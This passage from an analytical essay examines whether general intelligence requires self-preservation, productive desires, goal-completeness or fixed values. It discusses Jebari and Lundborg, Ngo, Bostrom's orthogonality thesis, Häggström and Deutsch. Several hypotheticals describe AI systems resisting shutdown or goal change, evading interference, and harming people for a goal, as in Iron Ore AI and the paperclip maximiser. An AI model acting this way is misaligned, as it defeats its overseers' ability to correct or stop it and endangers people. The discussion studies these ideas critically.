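*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes a similar case, a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. The robot would probably end its own existence if its teachers had raised it to expect maximum reward forever after death, but probably not if they had taught it to expect the minimum. The article also raises the question of whether a robot could learn to preserve itself or would need some of this to be innate. One practical reason to build some of it in is that a robot with only one body can't learn from a fatal mistake. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the surer it becomes that its present course is safe, whatever the real danger. A designer might therefore sensibly give a learning robot a hard-coded fear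 of cliffs, so that it wouldn't have to use its intelligence to discover that they are dangerous.

### A bacterium and a machine that accepts shutdown

Self-preservation is not sufficient for general intelligence. A bacterium maintains itself more thoroughly than any machine yet built, and its goals arise from its own survival, if any goals do, but it can't learn chess or repair a tap. Bruiger's definition of intelligence as the ability to survive would make every living thing intelligent, including the bacterium. His account of evolution explains why the bacterium's intelligence isn't general. In a stable environment, natural selection favours automatic behaviour that works reliably in one niche. General intelligence requires a large brain, which uses a lot of energy, and most species have survived without one.

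We can test whether self-preservation is necessary by imagining a machine with all the polymath's abilities. It looks after its equipment while it has a job to do, because it couldn't finish the job if it broke. When its operators decide to shut it down, it has no wish to prevent this, so it saves its notes for whoever takes over and stops.

This machine could do as well as any other on tests of how much it can achieve, how efficiently it learns and how closely it matches human abilities. If a test rewarded it for staying switched on, it could try to do so just as it would try to win a game. Hinton might object that such a capable machine would want to survive in order to achieve its goals, but that depends on the goals. Shah's helpful assistant, for example, would have no reason to carry on once its users wanted it to stop. It may be hard to build a machine that reliably works this way,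 but the idea is not contradictory.

Jaeger would say that the machine is a tool and the bacterium is an agent. He may be right, given what he means by "agent". But the machine could do nearly everything people hope AGI will do, while the bacterium could do almost none of it, so self-preservation is neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. A general intelligence that works on long tasks in dangerous places will probably take care of itself so that it can finish them, as a good courier does, without having survival as its goal.

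## Built-in values without general ability

The greenhouse robot has values and acts on them all day without hourly instructions. Someone could argue from this that it is an AGI:

1. A general intelligence is a self-motivated agent.
2. The greenhouse robot is a self-motivated agent.
3. The greenhouse robot is therefore a general intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow if the first premise means only that every general intelligence is self-motivated, because an agent could be self-motivated without being generally intelligent. Jaeger makes this weaker kind of claim, since he treats agency as one of several requirements for general intelligence. The argument works only if self-motivated agency is enough by itself for general intelligence.

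On that reading, the first premise is false under any definition that measures success at many goals, efficient learning or human abilities, because an agent with motives but hardly any skills would score close to zero. A definition based on survival fits the first premise better, but it makes the second false, because the robot's goals don't arise from a need to survive. The second premise is true in a loose sense, since the robot, like the program Motivated Explorer, acts on its own scale of better and worse. But if that were enough for AGI, Motivated Explorer would also qualify, even though it can do nothing outside its simulated town. The argument seems convincing only if "self-motivated" has a strict meaning in the first premise and a loose one in the second.

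A more careful version replaces "self-motivated agent" with "general agent", meaning one whose wants give it something to do in almost any situation. A dog lost in a strange town will soon look for food, shelter and company, while a chess program there has nothing to do. This is a kind of generality that depends on what the agent wants as well as on what it can do.

### Productive desires

Jebari and Lundborg (2019) develop this idea in detail in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*. They start from a standard philosophical model in which beliefs and desires together lead an agent to act. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, so a better map makes a journey easier but doesn't determine where the traveller wants to go. They say an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about, even if it has no feelings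 or brain. They are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to any system, even a thermostat, if doing so helps predict what it will do.

Philosophers call this the motivational theory of desire. Pineda-Oliva defends it in *Defending the motivational theory of desire* against rivals such as the evaluative theory, on which wanting something involves seeing it as good. A thermostat presumably sees nothing as good, so on that theory it would have no desires, and Jebari and Lundborg would have little basis for comparing machines with animals.

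They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. It usually does this by combining with beliefs to produce new desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that notices some salad comes to want that salad. A desire to make as many paperclips as possible is also very productive, although it sounds narrow, because almost anything might help or hinder making paperclips. AlphaZero's desire is unproductive. It wants the pieces on a digital board to be in a winning position, not to win chess matches. If it wanted to win matches and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play.

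A thermostat's desire is narrower still. According to Jebari and Lundborg, it desires only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading, and has no desire about the temperature of the room. A thermostat is therefore not stupid for failing to close the blinds on a hot day. If the sun shines directly on the thermometer, the thermostat will satisfy its desire even though it cools a room that is already cool.

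An agent is general, in this usage, to the extent that its desires are productive. A dog is a general agent, a thermostat is a very specialised one, and some machines come in between. Jebari and Lundborg say in a footnote that a set of situations is more diverse the more its members differ, on average, from their nearest neighbours in the set. Suppose that difference runs from 0 to 1. If each of a million chess positions differs by 0.01 from its nearest neighbour, the set's diversity is 0.01. Five situations in a dog's day, such as meeting a stranger or crossing a stream, might each differ by 0.5 from the nearest of the others, giving a diversity of 0.5. That result is sensible, but if the dog also learns to handle a near-copy of each situation, 0.01 away from the original, its score falls to 0.01, although it can now cope with twice as many situations. A better measure would be how close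 a situation chosen at random from all possible ones is to something the agent can deal with.

### A general agent with little intelligence

Jebari and Lundborg distinguish general agency from intelligence, which they define as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires. AlphaZero is superintelligent with respect to its one desire but isn't a general agent. Cats are very general but not superintelligent.

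Iron Ore AI, an imaginary machine, illustrates how an agent can have a built-in value without general ability. Its only desire, a very productive one, is to make pig iron from iron ore. At first it has few beliefs and can do very little, so its makers take it for an ordinary specialised machine. But it can improve itself, and it discovers that greater intelligence would help it make more iron. Later it learns that there is a lot of ore under people's homes, that removing the homes is the efficient way to reach it, and that the residents will object. It then starts planning how to deal with them. Jebari and Lundborg compare the machine to a dog because they see both as very general agents limited only by low intelligence.

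Iron Ore AI is already a general agent on its first day, when it can hardly do anything. The more careful version of the argument therefore fails as well. Even if somebody showed that the greenhouse robot's three values were highly productive, the robot would have a general agent's desires but still lack the abilities of a general intelligence. An agent can meet Jebari and Lundborg's definition of a "general agent" and still fail every test of ability in the earlier sections, so the term, though easily confused with AGI, means something different.

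### Whether narrow desires can become broad

Jebari and Lundborg's main conclusion is that a specialised agent can't turn itself into a general one. They are arguing against a possibility raised by Nick Bostrom, that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously in a system built to search for solutions. They reason as follows:

1. The world can confirm or correct a belief. Somebody who thinks it is raining can look out of the window.
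2. The world can't do this for a desire. A new desire has to come from one that the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A desire that comes from another desire stays within the same domain. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but wanting to move the pawn can't produce a desire to win.
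4. An agent that starts with only unproductive desires will therefore never give itself productive ones, however good it becomes at satisfying those it has.

The third step fits badly with Jebari and Lundborg's own definition of desire. If AlphaZero desired a winning position in their sense, it would be disposed to do whatever it believed would bring one about. If it came to believe during a game that somebody was about to unplug its computer, it would want to stop them, and that desire would be about something outside the game. The real AlphaZero never forms such a desire because it has no beliefs about plugs and can act only on the board. So its narrowness may lie in its beliefs and possible actions rather than its desires. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that AlphaZero doesn't want a winning position and simply produces moves. But if it isn't disposed to do whatever it believes will work,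 then by their definition it has no desire, productive or otherwise.

Jebari and Lundborg discuss a similar objection, which they credit to Linda Linsefors. A robotic lawnmower might learn that fallen sticks jam its blades, and so come to want to remove the tree that drops them. They answer that people read broad desires into machines that don't have them. A Roomba, the robotic vacuum cleaner, seems to want a clean room but really follows rules such as turning by some angle when it bumps into something. This is a fair description of a Roomba, but it doesn't show that a mower that did want short grass couldn't work out that the tree was in the way.

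### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020) soon after the journal *AI & Society* published it. He noticed that the article misquotes Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, writing "its goals" where they wrote "goals". The extra word means that a machine can count as highly intelligent if it is brilliant at achieving a single goal of its own, whereas the original definition requires it to do well at many different goals, which the environments supply. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

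Correcting the quotation doesn't settle the matter, because Jebari and Lundborg could drop it and still define intelligence relative to an agent's own desires, as the 2019 version of their article does. Ngo therefore also objects to the idea itself, because it counts agents as intelligent for achieving easy goals, like that of the machine that only wanted to stay where it was. If rocks had the goal of behaving like rocks, they would be superintelligent at it. Jebari and Lundborg require a superintelligent machine to be better than any human at achieving what it wants, but that doesn't rule out these cases, since people get hungry, tired or bored when they try to do nothing.

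This objection succeeds. It is still natural to say that AlphaZero plays chess with superhuman intelligence, but that is because good chess requires looking ahead and judging positions, not because chess is AlphaZero's goal. Success at one's own goals shows intelligence only if the goals are hard to achieve, and their difficulty doesn't depend on the agent's desires. Likewise, the greenhouse robot's success by its own three values is very little evidence of intelligence unless we know how difficult its greenhouse is to manage.

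Ngo's other main objection is to the second step of the argument. New desires can arise in two ways. An agent may work out that one thing would help it get another, which produces an instrumental desire. Training can also produce desires by changing the agent itself. An AI learning to play the video game StarCraft begins with no desires, but after enough adjustments to its internal settings, it wants to win. If desires could come only from earlier desires, it would be hard to explain where an AI got its first one.

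Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influences, and could count the training process as one. Ngo replies that their conclusion then depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. Some researchers call the part that chooses actions the agent and treat the part that adjusts it as external, while others treat the two as one system. On the second description, the system starts without general agency and may acquire it from the inside if its training environment is complex enough. Calling the combined system a general agent from the start, because its training process can adjust it to so many circumstances, would mean that natural selection is a general agent too. Ngo thinks it is clearer to call training and natural selection blind processes that can give rise to general agents.

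The argument still supports a modest claim, that reasoning about how to satisfy a desire doesn't by itself replace that desire with a broader final goal. A machine that stops learning when it leaves the factory, as the greenhouse robot does, won't develop a desire to run the farm. The claim doesn't rule out such a change in a machine still in training. A commenter on Ngo's reply complained that the article also ignores learning by imitation, which is how language models came to make plans.

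Simple desires can also add up to a complex one without any of them changing. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk that builds on Daniel Dennett's late work, proposes that complex desires about the world must consist of simpler ones. This is compatible with Jebari and Lundborg's view, although it sounds like the opposite. Evolution or a designer could assemble a dog's broad wants from many narrow ones, even though none of the narrow ones could have produced the rest by reasoning.

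### Twitching and wanting to twitch

Ngo prefers to say that a thermostat has no desires, and he regards this part of the disagreement as mostly about words. One reader still found the idea of productive desires useful and illustrated it with two robots. One robot twitches because its code makes it twitch, while the other wants to twitch, meaning that it tries to twitch as many times as possible before something destroys it, and only the robot that wants to twitch gives reason to worry about instrumental goals.

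An observer might not be able to tell the two robots apart on an ordinary day, but they respond differently to interference. If somebody clamps their arms, the first robot's motor strains against the clamp, while the second robot looks for a way to remove it and might later hide from the person who fitted it. The reader thought there might be a continuum between the two. Ngo replied that this continuum can be described as running from having no goal to having one, so there is no need for a special kind of unproductive goal at the low end.

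Jebari and Lundborg apply much the same test to a computer game that the physicist Max Tegmark describes. A program directs a character through a maze, scores points when the character rescues sheep, and can't score any more if a wolf kills the character. Tegmark says that the program learns to preserve the character's life. Jebari and Lundborg think it has only learned which sequence of moves scores well, because they say it wouldn't avoid other predators. That prediction is about one simple program, and a program trained in thousands of mazes with many kinds of danger might well avoid unfamiliar dangers.

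The greenhouse robot is a little way along this continuum. It can steer round a wheelbarrow to reach the dry tray, so it does more than repeat fixed movements. But if its water tank is empty, it still opens the valve over the seedlings. Anyone who wanted moist seedlings would fill the tank next, but the robot can't work out that the tank needs filling.

### The digger wasp

One story puts the digger wasp at the twitching end. When a female *Sphex* is ready to lay, she paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold. She goes in, apparently to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to inspect again. An engineer named Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that one wasp did this forty times, and that the wasp never thinks of pulling the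 cricket straight in. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story well known, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it back to the original observations and followed the later experiments. The results vary a great deal.

| Observer | Wasps | What happened when the prey kept moving |
|---|---|---|
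| Fabre, 1879 | One colony of *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit forty times, and the others he tested were as stubborn |
| Fabre, 1879 | Another colony of the same species | After two or three repeats, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in, and her neighbours did so sooner or later |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex*, on three days | She took the prey straight in after four, four and seven repeats |
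| Baerends, 1941 | A species of *Ammophila*, another digger wasp | Up to twenty repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | A different *Ammophila* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke out of the loop, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 stopped for other reasons |

Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' wasp, although his likely source, a popular biology book from 1931, describes it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Keijzer suggests that the simplified story spread because it suited both sides of an old argument. People who think minds are special can use it to show that insects don't have them, and people who think minds are mechanisms can use it to show how a mechanism may look like a mind.

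Repeating the visit isn't necessarily stupid. Some of Teschner's wasps turned round inside the burrow, so a wasp that skipped the visit would have had to learn another way to get into position to pull. Brockmann noted that prey easily gets stuck if a wasp drags it in backwards, so it makes sense to go in first. Baerends and his wife found more impressive behaviour than the loop in wasps that looked after several nests at once. They changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests and showed that a wasp assesses each nest in a single visit, then adjusts what she brings for the rest of that day, and even the next.

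So built-in behaviour can be flexible, and having built-in values is not enough reason to dismiss the greenhouse robot. But this flexibility serves one job. The wasp that keeps track of several larders shows no sign of using that memory for anything else. Its case also shows that interfering with an animal is a less decisive test than it seems, because an observer has to know what the behaviour is for to tell persistence from a stuck routine.

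### Taking on any goal

One could also ignore an agent's own goals and consider which goals somebody could give it. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (Shapira, 2023) calls an AI goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and effectively steer the future towards it. The name is an analogy with computers. The circuits of a 1970s arcade game such as Breakout could play only that game. Later machines used general-purpose processors, which can run any program and are now found even in electric toothbrushes. Shapira expects AI to shift similarly from systems made for one goal to systems that accept any goal.

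Readers of the essay cited the "no free lunch" theorem to object that, over all possible goals, a person would do no better than a machine that acted at random. A random machine would also eventually hit any reachable target. Shapira accepted that such a machine is a degenerate case and relied on the word "effectively". In his view, people are goal-complete because they can often think of something useful to do about a very broad range of goals, and other animals can't. This makes goal-completeness a matter of degree, which the comparison with computers makes harder to see.

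*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar idea more exactly, though it uses the term "general agent" differently from Jebari and Lundborg. Its agent receives a goal and the history so far, and chooses an action. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent has a failure rate of *δ* if, for every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 90% of the time and *δ* is 0.2, this robot has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

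They then prove that such an agent must contain a model of its environment. Somebody who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to another state, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which it pursues, since a competent agent will tend to choose the one it is more likely to achieve. For an outcome with a probability of 50% and an agent with a failure rate of 0.2, the error in the estimated probability is at most 25 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most about 8 if it can handle 101. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens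 and colleagues also show that this method cannot extract a model from an agent that is perfect at goals for the very next moment but has no competence at longer ones. A robot that only reacts to its latest sensor readings can therefore manage without a model.

The definition covers a single environment, so it doesn't guarantee much breadth. A lift that accepted any list of floors, including alternatives, would be a general agent in a world consisting of one lift shaft. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, so it examines their competence separately for small sets of goals. A definition of AGI based on goal-completeness would still have to specify how wide a range of goals is enough, as with the threshold for generality discussed at the start.

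"Taking on" a goal is also ambiguous. An employee who takes on the goal of selling insurance usually does it only for the salary. Few people could come to love selling insurance for its own sake because a manager asked them to. If goal-completeness meant accepting any *final* goal, it would exclude people, whom Shapira offers as the clearest example. It has to mean being able to pursue almost any goal as a means to something else.

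The ability to accept any final goal and the ability to pursue any subgoal are nonetheless related. A program that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle may first plan one to Sacramento, and it can use the same procedure for both. A planner that can pursue any subgoal already has most of what it would need to accept any final goal, if somebody could replace its current one. The seedling-loving polymath has a fixed final goal but can pursue nearly any subgoal. The greenhouse robot has neither ability, because nobody can give it a new goal without rewriting its code, and it doesn't form subgoals outside its routine.

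### What it takes to have a value

The greenhouse robot's code might contain only an instruction to open the valve when a sensor reads below 30%. If somebody left a wet sponge on the sensor, the seedlings would dry out and the robot would do nothing. So although it has been convenient to say that the robot values moist seedlings, it would be more accurate to say that it has a proxy, something simpler that usually goes along with what the programmer cared about.

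"Avoid damage" has the same problem. Jebari and Lundborg point out that "avoid pain" sounds like a specific desire but is very general. People who burn a hand on a stove also become careful with irons and campfires. They say a machine would have to be very general to understand what "avoid" means in a natural environment. The robot's programmer probably avoided this difficulty by telling it to stop whenever something came within ten centimetres, which protects it from wheelbarrows but not from a leaking roof.

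The gap between the words and any short rule is much larger for a value such as kindness. Sandis, in *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, suggests that "Be kind" can be an instruction to have a character trait, a reliable disposition to feel, act and perceive in certain ways. He denies that morality reduces to a code that lists which kinds of action are allowed. Such a list would fail for kindness, since telling a friend that their wedding speech is dull may be kind a week before the wedding and cruel five minutes before it. Judging which it is requires an understanding of speeches, embarrassment, and how long it takes to write a new speech.

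This suggests an argument that a narrow agent can't have rich values:

1. An agent that values kindness is disposed to act kindly in the varied situations where kindness is at stake.
2. No short rule identifies those situations or says what would be kind in them.
3. Recognising them requires a broad understanding of people and their circumstances.
4. An agent without that understanding may have a proxy for kindness, but it doesn't value kindness itself.

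One objection to the third step is that people can value things they understand poorly. A child may want to be good without knowing what that involves, and most people who value their health know little medicine. But they know they might be wrong, and change their minds when a parent or doctor corrects them. Likewise, a gardening robot that checked its sensor against the look of the leaves, and stopped trusting the sensor when the two disagreed, would have a better claim to value healthy plants than one that only followed the sensor. The third step is therefore slightly too strong. An agent can value something it does not yet understand well if it treats its way of recognising that thing as fallible, though even this takes more understanding than the greenhouse robot has.

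The second step also doesn't apply to every value. Narrow agents can have simple values, in whatever sense they have values at all. A thermostat's entire aim might be to respond to a certain reading, in which case it has no proxy problem because the reading doesn't stand for anything else.

If the argument is broadly right, a programmer couldn't make the greenhouse robot really kind just by adding a fourth line of code. The robot would also need a wide understanding of human life, and then it would no longer be a narrow system. It might even be a general intelligence, but it would qualify because of what it understood and could do, since a con artist may understand perfectly well what would be kind and not care. Simple values, unlike rich ones such as kindness, are no evidence of broad understanding.

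### The test cases compared

The table applies the main definitions to the seven test cases and the greenhouse robot. The scores in the first column are estimates because nobody can calculate them. The fourth column covers only the origin of an agent's goals, which Jaeger considers necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence.

The dog is the hardest animal to place. *Position Paper* (2025), on what to expect from AGI, treats the intelligence of animals, and especially of humans, as the only general intelligence that exists, so a dog has some of it. Shapira draws the line between humans and all other animals. The two views can agree about what dogs do and still differ over how much breadth is enough. The entries for a language model assume that developers run it in a loop with tools.

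| Case | Success at many goals | Efficient learning | Human abilities | Goals arise from survival | General agent (Jebari and Lundborg) | Goal-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low | No | No | No | No | No |
| Greenhouse robot | Very low | No | No | No | Hardly | No |
| Bacterium | Very low | Little, if any | No | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Digger wasp | Low | A little, within its niche | No | Yes | Slightly | No |
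| AlphaZero, once trained | Very low | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dog | Moderate | Yes, over a limited range | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model | High | Yes in new games, less clear elsewhere | Many, but unevenly | No | Yes, while it has a broad task | Largely, for goals that people can put into words |
| Person | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a means to other ends |

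## Whether a general intelligence can have fixed values

A better-known example than the seedling-loving polymath is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. In the usual story, it becomes far more intelligent than people and then turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Writers on AI risk tell the story as a warning, but it also bears on how to define general intelligence, because if such a machine is possible, a general intelligence can have fixed values.

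### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard argument that such a machine is possible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Since this skill can serve any end, the orthogonality thesis is fairly easy to defend, with minor exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to store a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

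Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

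Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a somewhat narrower thesis in three steps. He argues first that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised agents like AIXI and as physical machines. Second, if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very broad range of goals. Third, the same is true of any superintelligent agent that people could build, directly or indirectly. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and has no means of revising its aim of collecting reward. By that measure, the most intelligent agent has a fixed final goal, although nobody can build it.

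These are claims about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. That criticism is fair when the argument is about risk, but the modest claim is enough to answer a question about what a general intelligence *can* be. An agent could still start at any point on the graph and later move to another, so it takes a separate argument to show that its goals would stay the same.

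### Why an agent would keep its goals

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to the goal, as it does to preserve itself.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, and only a thousand if it changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. Saving forests would rate highly under the new goal, but the machine makes the choice using its current goal, which counts only paperclips, so it leaves that goal unchanged. It will still change its subgoals, such as which steelworks to buy.

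The same reasoning sometimes favours changing a goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser should obey because that means more paperclips, although a machine that refused all blackmail on principle might not. In Bostrom's less dramatic examples, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or drop a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and hardly ever applies.

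Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that an agent with an imperfect model of the world might change its goal by accident. It might also do so deliberately if it had to use shortcuts because working out the best action would take too long. Bostrom's argument therefore gives good reason to expect a rational agent to be reluctant to change its final goal, but it doesn't show that the agent never will. A designer can fix a value much more simply by giving the machine no way to alter it, as the greenhouse robot's programmer did.

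### Whether a goal needs a justification

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejects Bostrom's argument because it separates what an agent wants from what it believes. He thinks an agent can understand its goal only in terms of its understanding of the world.

In an example he takes from Steve Petersen, the maximiser has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it, and it is unclear whether its bent pieces of wire still count as paperclips. A technical definition would only postpone the difficulty. The definition of a metre, for instance, relies on the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second", which rely on physical theories that might turn out to be wrong. Someone whose goal was to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would now have to decide what to do instead.

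Agents usually keep the same goal when their understanding changes. A nineteenth-century doctor who learned about germs began to wash her hands, but her goal was still to keep her patients alive. Totschnig replies that if nobody can predict how a machine will come to interpret its goal, the machine is for practical purposes deciding the goal for itself. That doesn't follow, since nobody can predict a good chess program's moves either, and its aim never varies. The phlogiston case is harder because when a concept has to be abandoned completely, the original goal may not determine what the agent should do next. Even a goal that nobody has altered may therefore not be fixed in every respect.

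Totschnig has a further argument, which he considers incontrovertible:

1. A general intelligence understands the world, including itself and the nature of goals.
2. It therefore knows that a goal has a claim on it only if some higher value or principle supports that goal.
3. It will not pursue a goal that none of the values it recognises supports.
4. So it will not pursue just any goal that its makers give it.

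The second premise conflicts with the idea of a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. If every goal needs support from a higher value, then the higher values need support too, and the chain never ends. If the chain can end with a value that needs no support, the defender of the maximiser will ask why that value can't be making paperclips.

Totschnig considers four places where an AI might find its values: the objective world, its own reason, its evolution and its own will. If there are moral facts, or if reason requires certain values, he can answer the defender. Evolution and will help him less, because an AI that looked to its origins would find its makers' choices, and one that consulted its own will might find that it wanted to make paperclips.

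The third premise is also doubtful, because judging a goal to be groundless doesn't remove the desire for it. For example, people who conclude that life has no ultimate purpose generally still want to eat.

Dennis adds that an unchanging value need not make behaviour rigid. She describes a machine whose highest value is serving humanity, with making paperclips lower in its hierarchy. When the world has enough paperclips, the machine moves on to something more useful. Many people would call it fully autonomous, even though its highest value never changes.

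### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the case for catastrophe from superintelligent AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its supporters say that superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean *general* intelligence, which is like a person's but greater. When they say that any intelligence can go with any goal, they mean *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. The part of the argument that matters for fixed values is this:

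1. A general intelligence has all the mental abilities that people have.
2. People can reflect on their goals, revise them, and act on the revised ones.
3. So a general intelligence can do this too.
4. The orthogonality thesis therefore holds only for agents with a lesser kind of intelligence.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that a battle is not worth winning. They also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. In the scenarios that worry people, such a machine realises that it can't win at Go if somebody turns it off, so it is already thinking about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go, since any line between the two thoughts seems arbitrary.

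Häggström agrees that the machine could have this thought. But it would have to judge any other goal by its present one, which is the only standard it has. It could know that killing everyone would cause enormous suffering and still not care, because suffering doesn't affect how many games it wins. The third step of the argument is therefore true only in the sense that the machine could examine its goals, which doesn't mean it would find a reason to change them.

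Häggström admits that this reply would fail if three contested philosophical views were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that discovering them would make the agent act on them. He also concedes that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, Bostrom can still defend the orthogonality thesis, because an agent could be superb at planning without fully grasping those truths. But a machine unable to grasp something that people can grasp would fail any definition of AGI that required *all* human mental abilities. Under such a definition, whether the paperclip maximiser could be an AGI would depend on an unsettled question in moral philosophy.

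Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of picturing an agent's changing goals as a path and asking where such paths could end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they could end almost anywhere, and if there is one compelling moral truth, they all end there. An intermediate possibility is that there are several endpoints. Making paperclips might then be an unstable goal for a general intelligence, while some other goals would last.

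### Deutsch on obedience and creativity

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a mind with unchangeable goals would be general at all. He considers people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and expects an AGI to be one too. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why an AI with suitable goals couldn't happily serve people forever. Deutsch answered that in that case he "wouldn't call it general". His argument, there and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), is roughly as follows:

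1. Nobody can tell in advance which ideas a problem will require.
2. A general intelligence must therefore be free to consider any idea.
3. Objectives are "ideas like any others".
4. A general intelligence must therefore be free to revise any objective.

Deutsch's example is a machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity. If its makers had left it unable to think about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that the machine's knowledge should have no limits, but asked why its goals should have none. Deutsch replied that the machine would have to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight, and that to choose, it would need values it could change. But these are choices between means, like those the polymath makes when it decides how to get more water.

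The argument also depends on treating the ability to consider an idea as the ability to adopt it. A pacifist can study every argument for war, and even improve some of them, without wanting to enlist. To understand everything, a mind must be able to examine every objective, including its own, but it does not have to be able to adopt each one.

Deutsch also argues from history that forcing creativity into a single channel damages it. He thinks that prehistoric cultures trained people to conform so thoroughly that there was hardly any progress for hundreds of thousands of years, and that an AGI project that warped its machine's creativity would fail in the same way. If he is right about prehistory, however, these cultures suppressed new behaviour of every kind, including new means to old ends. Someone devoted to one end can still be very inventive. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem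 for about seven years and had to create new mathematics to prove it. He was free to give up, but that freedom does not seem to have helped him find the proof.

Deutsch seems to think an AGI could have a fixed goal. He writes that setting out to create "an AGI that cannot help playing chess" would be immoral, like raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life. He would have little reason to condemn this if he thought it was impossible, and he calls the result an AGI.

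David Deutsch says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". This may well be what makes somebody a person in his sense. But if "AGI" means an artificial person, we would need another name for a machine that could cure diseases, prove theorems and run a company for motives it had not chosen.

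### Whether a general mind needs one goal

Both sides often assume that a general mind has a final goal at its centre. In the 2022 post *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned this and called the kind of mind people usually assume a "wrapper-mind". Its outer layer holds one unchanging goal and controls when the mind uses its other abilities. The mind's capability comes from those abilities rather than from the outer layer. A paperclip maximiser's skill at chess, for example, comes from what it has learned about chess, since wanting paperclips doesn't help it find a good move. People seem to manage without such a layer, and nostalgebraist sees no good reason to expect that AGIs must have one.

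nostalgebraist's point seems right, and it means that general intelligence does not require a fixed final goal. One could object that something has to settle conflicts between a mind's aims, and that whatever does this is in effect its final goal. But anyone can describe an agent's behaviour afterwards as the pursuit of some goal, and for most people that description would need revising every few years, so the goal would not be fixed. This doesn't rule out a general intelligence with a fixed final goal, since somebody might still build a wrapper-mind.

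*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) raises a practical difficulty. In a fully separated design, one part predicts what will happen, another ranks the outcomes, and a planner searches for the best course of action. An engineer could replace the ranking part and leave the rest alone. Machine learning often produces something quite different, because training a system to respond well without planning everything from scratch takes less computation.

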